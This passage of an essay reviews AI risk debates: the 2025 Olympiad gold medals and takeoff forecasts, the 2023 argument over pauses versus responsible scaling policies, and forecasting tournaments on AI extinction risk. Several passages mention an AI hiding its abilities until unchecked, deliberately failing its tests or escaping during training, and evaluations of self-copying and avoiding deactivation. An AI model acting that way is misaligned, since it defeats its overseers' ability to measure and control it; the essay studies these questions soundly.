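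Luck affected the result too. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (August 2025), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The contest normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five were easy or medium and the sixth was very hard. Since 2000, only one other year had so many easy or medium problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI had already solved elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that the medals mostly showed better reliability, since each model had one chance to submit a proof for each problem and five of its proofs had no logical gaps.

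Christiano had partly foreseen this. In 2022 he worried that an AI would get four tries and need only one favourable year. But he expected any such success to come from a traditional theorem prover good at geometry and inequalities, and the medals went to language models writing ordinary proofs. He later wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been faster than he expected, at around the 90th percentile of his forecast.

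### Surprise and smooth curves

The gold medal surprised a lot of people. In the forecasts Mowshowitz quotes, the median date for the first one was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the result surprised even many of his colleagues, and that Alexander Wei, who led the work, had pursued "a research idea few believed in".

That sounds like the *secrets* in Yudkowsky's argument against Christiano. If most people at a leading laboratory doubted the right idea, competition had not made the path obvious to everyone. But Google announced the same score two days later, using what Brown called a somewhat different approach, so whatever secret OpenAI had gave it little lead in this contest. Yudkowsky can fairly say that the result was hard to foresee, while Christiano can point to several well-funded competitors who worked on the problem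 and succeeded at about the same time, a year after one of them reached silver.

On some graphs, the medal fits a gradual trend. Wei ordered four mathematics tests by how long the best humans need per problem: about 0.1 minutes, one minute, ten minutes and, at the IMO, 100 minutes. He described AI's progress through these tests as a steady climb. METR plots a similar quantity, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time people take. One mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes judged from METR's plot that AI was solving problems of about an hour and a half "right on time".

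So the same event shocked forecasters and was close to a trend line. The argument about Go was similar, but this case favours Yudkowsky more. Christiano took his Go trend from a graph drawn before AlphaGo, whereas in 2022 he had almost no trend to use for the Olympiad, and people noticed the smooth curve mainly after the fact. A curve through different kinds of tests also depends on which tests someone chose to include.

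Even a reliable curve of AI progress may not show when the most important change will happen. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal about a modest improvement, but growth from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely. Measured progress would also look slow if an AI hid its abilities until it no longer needed to, as Yudkowsky feared.

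The most relevant measurement would be of AI's ability to do AI research. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that people could measure how well AI systems made further progress without human input, and that he expected this to improve continuously. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the number would reflect the change in quality that people had felt. His objection applies to any such measure. An AI might do 90% of the steps in a research project and still need a person for the rest, so its score could rise for years before it could work alone.

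Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a testable disagreement when they compared the effects of better software and more hardware. Yudkowsky suggested that doubling the world's hardware might bring advanced AI about three months closer, while Christiano guessed about a year. Yudkowsky expected software to matter increasingly as AI approached human level, and expected this to be visible before the end. Christiano expected that making and improving hardware and software would account for 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over its own development. These forecasts concern the mechanism of takeoff, unlike a forecast about an Olympiad medal, and could be proved right or wrong while there was still time to act.

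Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky turned them into a bet. METR's guess about Anthropic's recent acceleration, mentioned earlier, is relevant to the same mechanism, but an acceleration fits both views, since Christiano also expected progress to become abrupt once AI took over the research. The two views differ on whether a long period of increasingly useful, partly automated research comes first, and on how much of the economy changes during it.

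### The 2025 book, and betting on one step at a time

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means sufficiently powerful AI. In a blog post of the same name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had read a draft, summarised Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that an AI might soon exceed human abilities and then kill everyone on Earth in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with".

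This warning has at least three parts: such an AI may come soon, it will have a goal its makers didn't intend, and it will be able to kill everyone. None of them requires a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky feared a slow one too. But a gradualist can accept that AI will soon exceed human abilities and still reject the book's title, because the title implies that no developer can learn enough from weaker systems to get the stronger one right. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2021 about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

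The Olympiad medal is evidence about the first part of the story because it makes AI that exceeds human abilities look nearer, but it is almost no evidence about what goals such an AI would have. The Caplan bet covers the whole story and has a deadline. If Caplan wins in 2030, Yudkowsky may have been wrong about the danger, or right about it but a few years early, and the outcome won't show which. The difference matters for strategy because someone who was merely early should keep preparing.

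An older bet concerns whether the world would survive an unaligned superintelligence, regardless of when it arrives or how fast takeoff is. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of that outcome is below 1%. The reader was quite certain that any future AI would be unaligned and that the world would survive it, so his only real doubt was whether superintelligence would arrive.

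Settling even this bet requires both sides to agree that a particular AI is superintelligent and unaligned. It can pay out only if Yudkowsky is wrong, because if he is right, nobody will be alive to settle it. When a threat model ends in extinction, only bets on earlier steps can inform strategy, such as whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next. Christiano and Yudkowsky made different predictions about that, but they put probabilities on the Olympiad instead.

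## 2023: Pausing development versus responsible scaling policies

Whether safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next became an urgent question in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Some people who feared a catastrophe wanted developers to stop training its successors immediately, while others, including Christiano, wanted developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would stop.

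### From the open letter to the October exchange

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it.

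No major laboratory paused. In September the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, hosted a week of debate about whether to campaign for a pause. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests showed danger. That month Anthropic, a developer founded by former OpenAI employees, published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). The policy drew on work by ARC Evals (now METR), a testing group inside Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

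In October, as the British government prepared to host a summit on AI safety, several people tried to influence what it would endorse. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP, defended the new policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). About ten days later, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused supporters of RSPs of hiding their real beliefs in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Christiano set out his own view at almost the same time in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). The next day, Siméon Campos attacked the whole framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, followed within the week and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

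### How a responsible scaling policy works

Under an RSP, a developer first sets a threshold by naming a capability that its present safeguards couldn't contain. One of ARC's examples, which Campos quotes, is the ability to guide most people with a life sciences degree through making a biological weapon about as well as a specialist with a PhD could without AI. The developer then tests its models for that capability at set intervals. If a model passes the threshold and the developer lacks the required safeguards, the developer stops training or releasing stronger models until it has them.

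Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic's models in 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. At that level, by Christiano's account, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights so well that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before going further, it would have to publish a definition of ASL-4, with tests, and get its board's approval.

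The tests were supposed to overestimate what a model could do. A commenter under Christiano's post who had helped draft the methods wrote that a model should count as able to do a task if it succeeded only 10% of the time, after testers had given it extra training, good tools and about $1,000 of computing power per task. Testers would run the tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, they would test about every seven months. A model could narrowly miss the threshold and then grow almost fourfold before anyone checked again, so the developer must set the threshold well short of the real danger.

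Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation might test whether a model could copy itself to other computers if it tried, while a safety evaluation would test whether it would try. He thought careful engineers could already do the first kind reliably, but nobody knew how to do the second. He therefore wanted each RSP to leave an explicit gap for the safety evaluations of the most dangerous models. Researchers would fill the gap by learning to understand what happens inside a neural network, and if they failed, the developer would have to stay paused.

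### The case for waiting until the tests fail

Hubinger's main argument was that a pause and an RSP are nearly the same thing. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask developers and governments to write that condition into an RSP. Someone who wants a permanent stop can ask for a condition that nobody could meet. Hubinger thought the campaigners lacked a concrete request. He also argued that companies would more readily agree to give up profits from a future model than profits they were already making, and that each small agreement would make the next one easier to get. He expected governments to turn the voluntary policies into law.

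The two policies differ more than this suggests, because they take effect at different times. A pause in 2023 would have begun with GPT-4, whereas an RSP lets developers continue until a model fails a test. Hubinger's plan is therefore safe only if a model fails the test before it becomes dangerous. Christiano thought Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold was "well over 90%" likely to be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe. He thought the risk from existing models was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to danger.

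The anonymous laboratory researcher gave three other reasons to wait. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came. People would have seen more evidence of danger by then, so they would tolerate a longer pause. Almost anyone, including people who thought very dangerous systems were decades away, could agree that developers shouldn't build a system that tests show to be very dangerous.

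One would expect all this from people who think AI will improve in visible steps. But Belrose made the same assumption and thought it counted against any pause.

### Belrose's objection and the arithmetic of overhang

Belrose expected takeoff to be gradual unless somebody interfered with it. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs, because people fix complicated systems by watching them fail and correcting them, and a fast takeoff leaves no time for that. In her view, a pause would do harm in three ways. Researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already. Research would move underground or to countries with weaker rules. And an overhang of unused hardware could cause a fast takeoff.

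For her first point, she used the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to study, as a sort of natural experiment. She thought their theories from that time had aged badly. But researchers during a pause in 2023 would have had GPT-4 to study. One advocate of a global stop claimed there were hundreds of doctoral theses to write on aligning existing models.

To illustrate the overhang argument, suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and governments freeze training for two years while everyone keeps making and buying chips as before. When the freeze ends, a developer can use 5 × 5 = 25 times as much computing power as the largest earlier run used, in a single run lasting a few months. Without the freeze, it would have trained a model with 5 times as much after one year and could have studied that model before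 training a larger one.

The developer ends up no further ahead than it would have been without a pause. It misses out on experience with the intermediate model, and safety researchers get two years with the old one.

The figure of 25 also depends on companies continuing to buy chips they aren't allowed to use for training. Belrose's own estimate was that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which makes AI 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, but only about 1.7 times faster after two. To reach 25 in two years, companies would also have to multiply their spending by about 3.8 every year. They might increase it somewhat, because the same chips can run existing models for customers, but a ban on new models would surely weaken the reason to invest.

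| During a two-year freeze on training | Growth per year | Jump on release |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve and spending grows as before | 5× | 25× |
| Chips improve but spending stays flat | 1.32× | 1.7× |
| Governments also stop any growth in available chips | 1× | None |

The last row shows why restrictions on chip production matter so much to this dispute. Even these restrictions wouldn't remove the overhang completely, because researchers could keep improving algorithms. A rough estimate at the time was that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 2.5 each year. Over two years, that multiplies the jump in every row by 6.25, so the first becomes about 156-fold and the last 6.25-fold.

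Governments could also end the freeze slowly. If they let the largest training run grow tenfold a year while the available computing power kept growing fivefold, a 25-fold gap between the two would take about 4.6 years to close. Belrose replied that this would still be faster than normal growth, and that politicians would probably end a pause suddenly or haphazardly. The argument fails if the pause does not have to end in a jump, for instance because it lasts until researchers know how to build stronger systems safely.

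A responsible scaling policy (RSP) that stopped every developer for two years would create the same overhang as a pause. The laboratory researcher acknowledged this, but thought the effect would be smaller because progress would have slowed by the time models failed the tests. That is a separate forecast, and the case for a conditional pause looks weaker without it.

A pause could be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. One forum commenter guessed that a six-month pause would give researchers six more months with current models but about three fewer months with stronger ones later. On that guess, the pause helps unless a month of safety research on the stronger models is worth more than two months on the current ones. People who thought GPT-4 was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about dangerous AI would reject that tradeoff, while those who thought researchers had barely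 begun to understand it would accept.

### Campos on risk without numbers

Campos had worked for about ten months on AI standards in European and international bodies, and he judged RSPs against the methods used in other dangerous industries. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. American reactor designs, for example, must have a theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers then list everything that could go wrong, estimate each probability, and change the design until the total is low enough.

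RSPs skip the first step, which is to set an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic wrote in its policy that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Similarly, ARC's biological-weapons threshold refers to a majority of people with a life sciences degree, but ARC doesn't explain why it would be acceptable for a tenth of them to gain the ability to develop such weapons.

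Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their answers were above 1% and as high as 5%. This informal poll is weak evidence of the actual risk, but it shows how differently people interpreted the same policy. Christiano accepted part of the criticism, writing that it was reasonable to object to the word "responsible" if private companies were imposing a 1% risk of extinction.

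Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". ARC's framework allowed a developer to continue past its limits if it believed that more reckless competitors would otherwise get ahead. Every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones, he wrote, so this exception would cancel the commitment just when it was needed. Anthropic's first policy had only a weak version of the clause. (In 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone.)

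Campos answered the objection that nobody could have put a meaningful number on these risks in 2023 by saying that nuclear engineers began making such estimates in the 1970s, when they understood accidents poorly, and improved through practice. He seems right that a stated number, even a bad one, makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments. But such a number doesn't settle whether to pause, because a company could set its acceptable risk at 5% and continue development.

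### What each position assumed

The table compares the assumptions in these texts. It includes some that people stated only in replies to readers.

| | Takeoff or timing | Evaluations | The next models | Overhang | Partial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | Gradual unless a pause disrupts it | Not discussed | Probably controllable | Large and dangerous | A partial pause is worse than none |
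| Laboratory researcher | Makes little difference | Very likely to catch danger in time | Probably not catastrophic | Smaller if the pause comes later | A condition tied to harm wins wide support |
| Hubinger | Time to revise the rules repeatedly | Good for capability, not for safety | Worrying from the generation after next | Not discussed | Early wins lead to stronger rules |
| Christiano | Warning signs probably come first | Rough, but set early enough | Defensible with a good plan | A risk if chips are exempt | RSPs make regulation easier |
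| Karnofsky | Possibly transformative within a few years | Science too weak to rule out danger | A modest scale-up might be catastrophic | A risk of a badly designed pause | Depends on the details |
| Campos | Too little time to revise the rules | Don't show that a model is safe | ASL-3 already unacceptable | Not discussed | False reassurance |
| Leahy and Alfour | Little time left | Not discussed | Over 10% chance that everyone dies without a stop | Not discussed | Make a full stop harder to win |

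The later critics in the October exchange mostly argued from short timelines and slow governments. Yudkowsky's scenario was in the background, but nobody relied on an AI improving itself within days. Someone could accept Christiano's whole account of takeoff and still agree with Campos, if the gradual period would end before regulators had revised anything.

People's estimates of the probability of doom predict their strategies surprisingly badly. In one forum exchange, Hubinger put the probability of doom at around 80% and still preferred RSPs backed by law to a global stop, which he considered unworkable. Belrose, who put the risk from failed alignment at 1–2%, opposed both a local and a global pause. Karnofsky put the probability of a world run by misaligned AI anywhere from 10% to 90%, but still had fairly definite views about policy.

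### The pause that almost everyone would have accepted

Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. His ideal pause would cover larger models, the most relevant chips, and any algorithmic advances that made general AI much more capable. It would end when researchers could show that the next step carried a negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume before the following step. He thought this cycle of small advances and pauses might reasonably last for decades.

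Christiano similarly said that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also limited computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs could. The commenter who had helped draft ARC's tests would also have stopped scaling if they could have decided for the whole world, because they saw a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 that existing models could become dangerous with the right additions.

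Supporters and critics of RSPs therefore agreed about the best policy more than the titles of their pieces suggest. They disagreed mostly about which policies governments would adopt, and what would happen if governments adopted only part of one. The clearest test case is a pause on large training runs that covers the United States or the West but not China, and that doesn't limit chips.

- Belrose thought it would be harmful, because research would move to less careful places and overhang would build up.
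- Christiano called its effects on risk "more ambiguous", for the same two reasons.
- Karnofsky thought an American version would probably be good, if Congress passed it with broad public support and meant it to last until the science improved. He hoped it would convince other countries that the danger was serious.

Karnofsky thought the same pause would be bad if a president ordered it, enforced it unevenly and left it for the next president to cancel. He stressed that he had little confidence in either judgement. The three each reached a different verdict on much the same law, partly because they disagreed about how foreign governments would react.

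Belrose also opposed a pause that could be made to work. She told a critic that enforcing a global pause would probably require something like a world government, and that if the pause worked, the chance of permanent tyranny would be about 30–40%. By her estimates, a successful pause would be at least 15 times as likely to cause permanent tyranny as to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The critic answered that countries had limited nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections without creating a world government. Someone who put either the risk of misalignment at 50% or the risk of tyranny at 1% would have little reason to accept her argument against a successful pause.

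Evidence about public support for a pause was thin. A commenter on Karnofsky's post said that surveys showed many people in favour of a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that they would still favour it once it threatened to dismantle a company like Nvidia, and surveys that don't mention such consequences can't show whether they would.

### Where they named a crux

The best attempt to explain the disagreement came from a commenter on the laboratory researcher's post, who suggested that the main crux was takeoff speed. The commenter thought that once an AI was reliable enough to be a great general assistant, only a tiny further step would make it a great chief executive. In that case, the world could look almost normal just before AI became uncontrollable, and the safest time to pause might already have come.

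The researcher replied that takeoff speed hardly mattered. ARC had 12 tasks to test whether an AI could survive and copy itself without human help. An AI that could complete 10 of them would trigger the pause long before AI had automated a fifth of the economy's tasks. To defeat the plan, an AI would have to escape during training or deliberately fail its tests before it could complete 10 of the tasks. The researcher considered the chance of this negligible.

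The commenter then argued that the pause could still come too late, even if the test worked and every company obeyed it, because better algorithms might let somebody else reach the same ability with much less hardware. A larger safety margin would help, but then it was unclear why it hadn't already triggered a pause. The researcher proposed to keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the rules as algorithms improved. By the end they roughly agreed on what to do, although they still disagreed about takeoff. The commenter would accept a well-designed conditional pause if the people running it took fast takeoff seriously.

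The commenter's belief about takeoff was therefore only partly a crux. It changed how early they wanted the pause to begin. Because timing is a matter of degree, the two could bargain over it in a way that people arguing about "pause" and "RSP" could not.

Hubinger proposed a similar crux in reply to Campos. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and found it frustrating that Campos had spent almost the whole essay on that point. He thought the important question was whether RSPs would make later regulation easier or harder. Campos seemed to him to assume timelines so short, or a takeoff so fast, that governments would never get to revise their first attempt at regulation. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic effects to create many opportunities for new laws in quick succession.

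This reading was fair, since Campos had written that he opposed turning weak RSPs into law mostly because there was so little time before the risk rose. He asked for an example of any field where a loose framework had become strict within five years. Aviation's framework had become strict over decades, in response to successive crashes.

At the start of 2025, a commenter returned to Hubinger's post and argued that the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. Anthropic still hadn't published its requirements for ASL-4, and the commenter saw no likely route to durable American regulation if timelines were short. The commenter would have accepted the post's title if it had referred to RSPs enforced by international regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. Both described the post accurately, but government action hadn't happened, and that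 was the step on which Hubinger and Campos had disagreed.

In another exchange, with an advocate of a global stop, Hubinger suggested that they disagreed mainly about how dangerous the current models were. He was confident that developers could use at least a hundred times more computing power without ending the world, and said he would start to worry about the generation after next. The advocate answered that this was only a couple of years away. Developers have since trained several stronger generations without causing human extinction, so Hubinger was right about the next models. This is weak evidence that continuing was wise, because a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster would also turn out well 90% of the time.

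A commenter on Belrose's essay thought the crux of the debate was whether other countries would join a pause. That seems close to true for Christiano and Karnofsky, but it can't have been Belrose's only crux, because she also opposed a global pause.

A reader disputed Christiano's estimate that very good RSPs could reduce risk tenfold. The reader gave a 60% chance of catastrophe and thought even a strong international treaty would reduce it only to about 50%, because if alignment is extremely hard, a few extra years won't be enough to solve it. Christiano replied that in that case a very good RSP would require a much longer pause. He guessed there was roughly a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years once it understood the danger well. His tenfold estimate also assumed international regulation and excellent implementation, which he considered the hard part. Much of their disagreement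 was therefore about whether a world that understood the danger would keep development paused.

### The argument about candour

Leahy and Alfour objected more to what they saw as dishonesty in AI safety than to how RSPs would work. They said that many people in the field privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly supported something weaker to look reasonable. Politicians and investors then told campaigners for a stop that most experts disagreed with them. Leahy and Alfour called hiding one's real view lying, even if nobody had said anything false, and singled out Christiano for his silence.

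They had some grounds for complaint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed his company's RSP on a podcast on 6 October and described stopping as an "extreme position" that he had some sympathy for but that didn't make much sense to him. ARC had presented RSPs as a potential middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. A politician who heard only this could easily have concluded that the inventors of RSPs considered a pause unreasonable, but several of them would have preferred a global pause.

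The word "lying" was harder to defend. One reader described a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because it might pass. This isn't dishonest unless the campaigner conceals the preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at the laboratories and at Open Philanthropy actually believed what Leahy and Alfour wanted them to say, and worried that genuine disagreement would start to look like dishonesty. Christiano stated his view of a global pause plainly in a post published at almost the same time. Karnofsky published his own post partly because people had asked him to be explicit, and because he didn't want his lack of campaigning to be mistaken for opposition.

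The accusation reflected a factual disagreement about politics. Karnofsky and Christiano treated the unpopularity of a global pause mostly as a constraint to work around. Leahy and Alfour thought it was unpopular largely because the experts who favoured it kept quiet, and that a stop would become feasible if they all spoke up. The laboratory researcher expected that a successful public campaign would instead lead companies to spend their effort on looking safe and make the issue too controversial for governments to act on.

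Readers of Christiano's post had a milder version of the same argument. One thought that requiring scientists to endorse the most extreme policy had often hurt a cause, and compared it to making climate scientists say that ending capitalism would stop global warming. Another replied that a person can name both the policy that would solve the problem and the one that has a chance of passing in the same sentence, and wanted such a sentence in every RSP and regulatory proposal.

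Campos asked Karnofsky for a similar statement at the top of ARC's description of RSPs, saying that its supporters would prefer a global pause if they could have one. Karnofsky later reported that METR had edited the text in that direction, mainly in a footnote.

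## 2019–2025: Structured attempts to find the cruxes

The cruxes in the 2023 argument about pausing came out mostly in comment threads, after people had published their positions. Other researchers have looked for cruxes deliberately, first by diagramming the arguments and later by collecting probability estimates from people who disagreed.

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main hypotheses in AI alignment, such as that progress towards advanced AI will be discontinuous. Arrows connected the hypotheses to the scenarios and research plans they supported. A later project, Modelling Transformative AI Risks, developed the idea into a larger software model that could include probabilities. Maps like these help people see that an argument about a research plan may come from a disagreement several steps earlier. But the arrows don't show how much a hypothesis matters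 to a particular person, which depends on how likely they think it is and how much their conclusion would change if it proved true or false.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, collecting probability estimates from specialists in various dangers and from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on the accuracy of extinction forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

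*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hardly anyone changed their mind. The two groups' forecasts for the next few years were often much closer.

One of the shorter-term forecasts concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. The experts' smaller error is only weak evidence that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. In FRI's next study, people who put the risk of extinction at around 0.1% still gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically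 relevant cognitive work by 2100, so faster progress alone would not have changed their minds.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because participants hadn't engaged properly. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023.

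FRI recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

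The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

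Even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts shortly after GPT-4 came out, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI risk more strongly than they had expected. Only one of the six said the change came from better understanding a sceptical argument, which was about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived.

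Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer run, and deeper differences in worldview.

They found moderate evidence against the first. In a final survey, each group could list the other's best arguments. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard, progress was fast, and competition would make developers careless.

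A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's list left out the first claim on it, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making this claim, so the omission may mean little. But it suggests that each side saw its own expected outcome as the default and the other side's as a chain of unlikely events.

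Lack of convergence isn't unusual in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34% reported some change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, while FRI's participants had to forecast an event decades away.

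### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. It chose four questions for a more careful forecast that took about an hour.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was. Their probability of catastrophe if the answer was no could then be calculated, because a person's current forecast must be the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is.

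The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Two participants, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned), gave these answers:

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
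| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

*Value of information* measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for a yes. The formula below reproduces the study's published figures:

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*))

Here D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), with logarithms to base 10. It measures how much lower someone's average score is if they forecast *p* when the right probability is *q*, and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because many participants gave very low probabilities, and it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula still gives the change from 15% to 18% about nine times as much weight as the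 smaller one, but squaring the differences would have given it 900 times as much.

For Yael, D is 0.0066 if the answer to the METR question is yes and 0.0016 if it is no. Weighting these values by Yael's probabilities for each answer gives a VOI of about 0.0032. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe happens would have the highest possible VOI, about 0.234 for Yael, so the METR question provides about 1.35% of the maximum. For Blake it provides about 0.01%, because Blake's forecast barely changes with either answer.

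*Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much closer two people's forecasts should be once they learn the answer to a question. The gap between forecasts *a* and *b* is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and VOD is the present gap minus the expected gap once the answer is known. Weighting the possible answers requires a single probability of yes, so FRI uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds. For Blake and Yael, this gives 22.17%.

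Their gap is now 0.4928. It would grow to 0.6961 if METR found the dangerous abilities and shrink to 0.4010 if it didn't, so the expected gap is 0.4665, about 5% smaller than the present one. The study's headline result, that one of its best cruxes should close about 5% of the disagreement, comes from this calculation.

Rosenberg and colleagues also express this as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They seem to have calculated the second figure by applying the percentage reduction from the logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the gaps in percentage points gives about 21.7, a fall of one point.

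A question can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two people give different probabilities for its answer. Neither person can expect their own forecast to move on average, so if Blake and Yael had given the same probability of a yes, their expected gap could not be smaller than their present one. Nearly all of the convergence here comes from weighting the outcomes by a 22% chance of a yes, when Yael expected 31.5%. Another pair, Flint and Riley, gave the METR question a 1% and a 55% chance of a yes, and it should close about 23% of their gap.

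### What would change each side's mind by 2030

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but few of these differences explained much of their disagreement about catastrophe. The table gives some of the median answers. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
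|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
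| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

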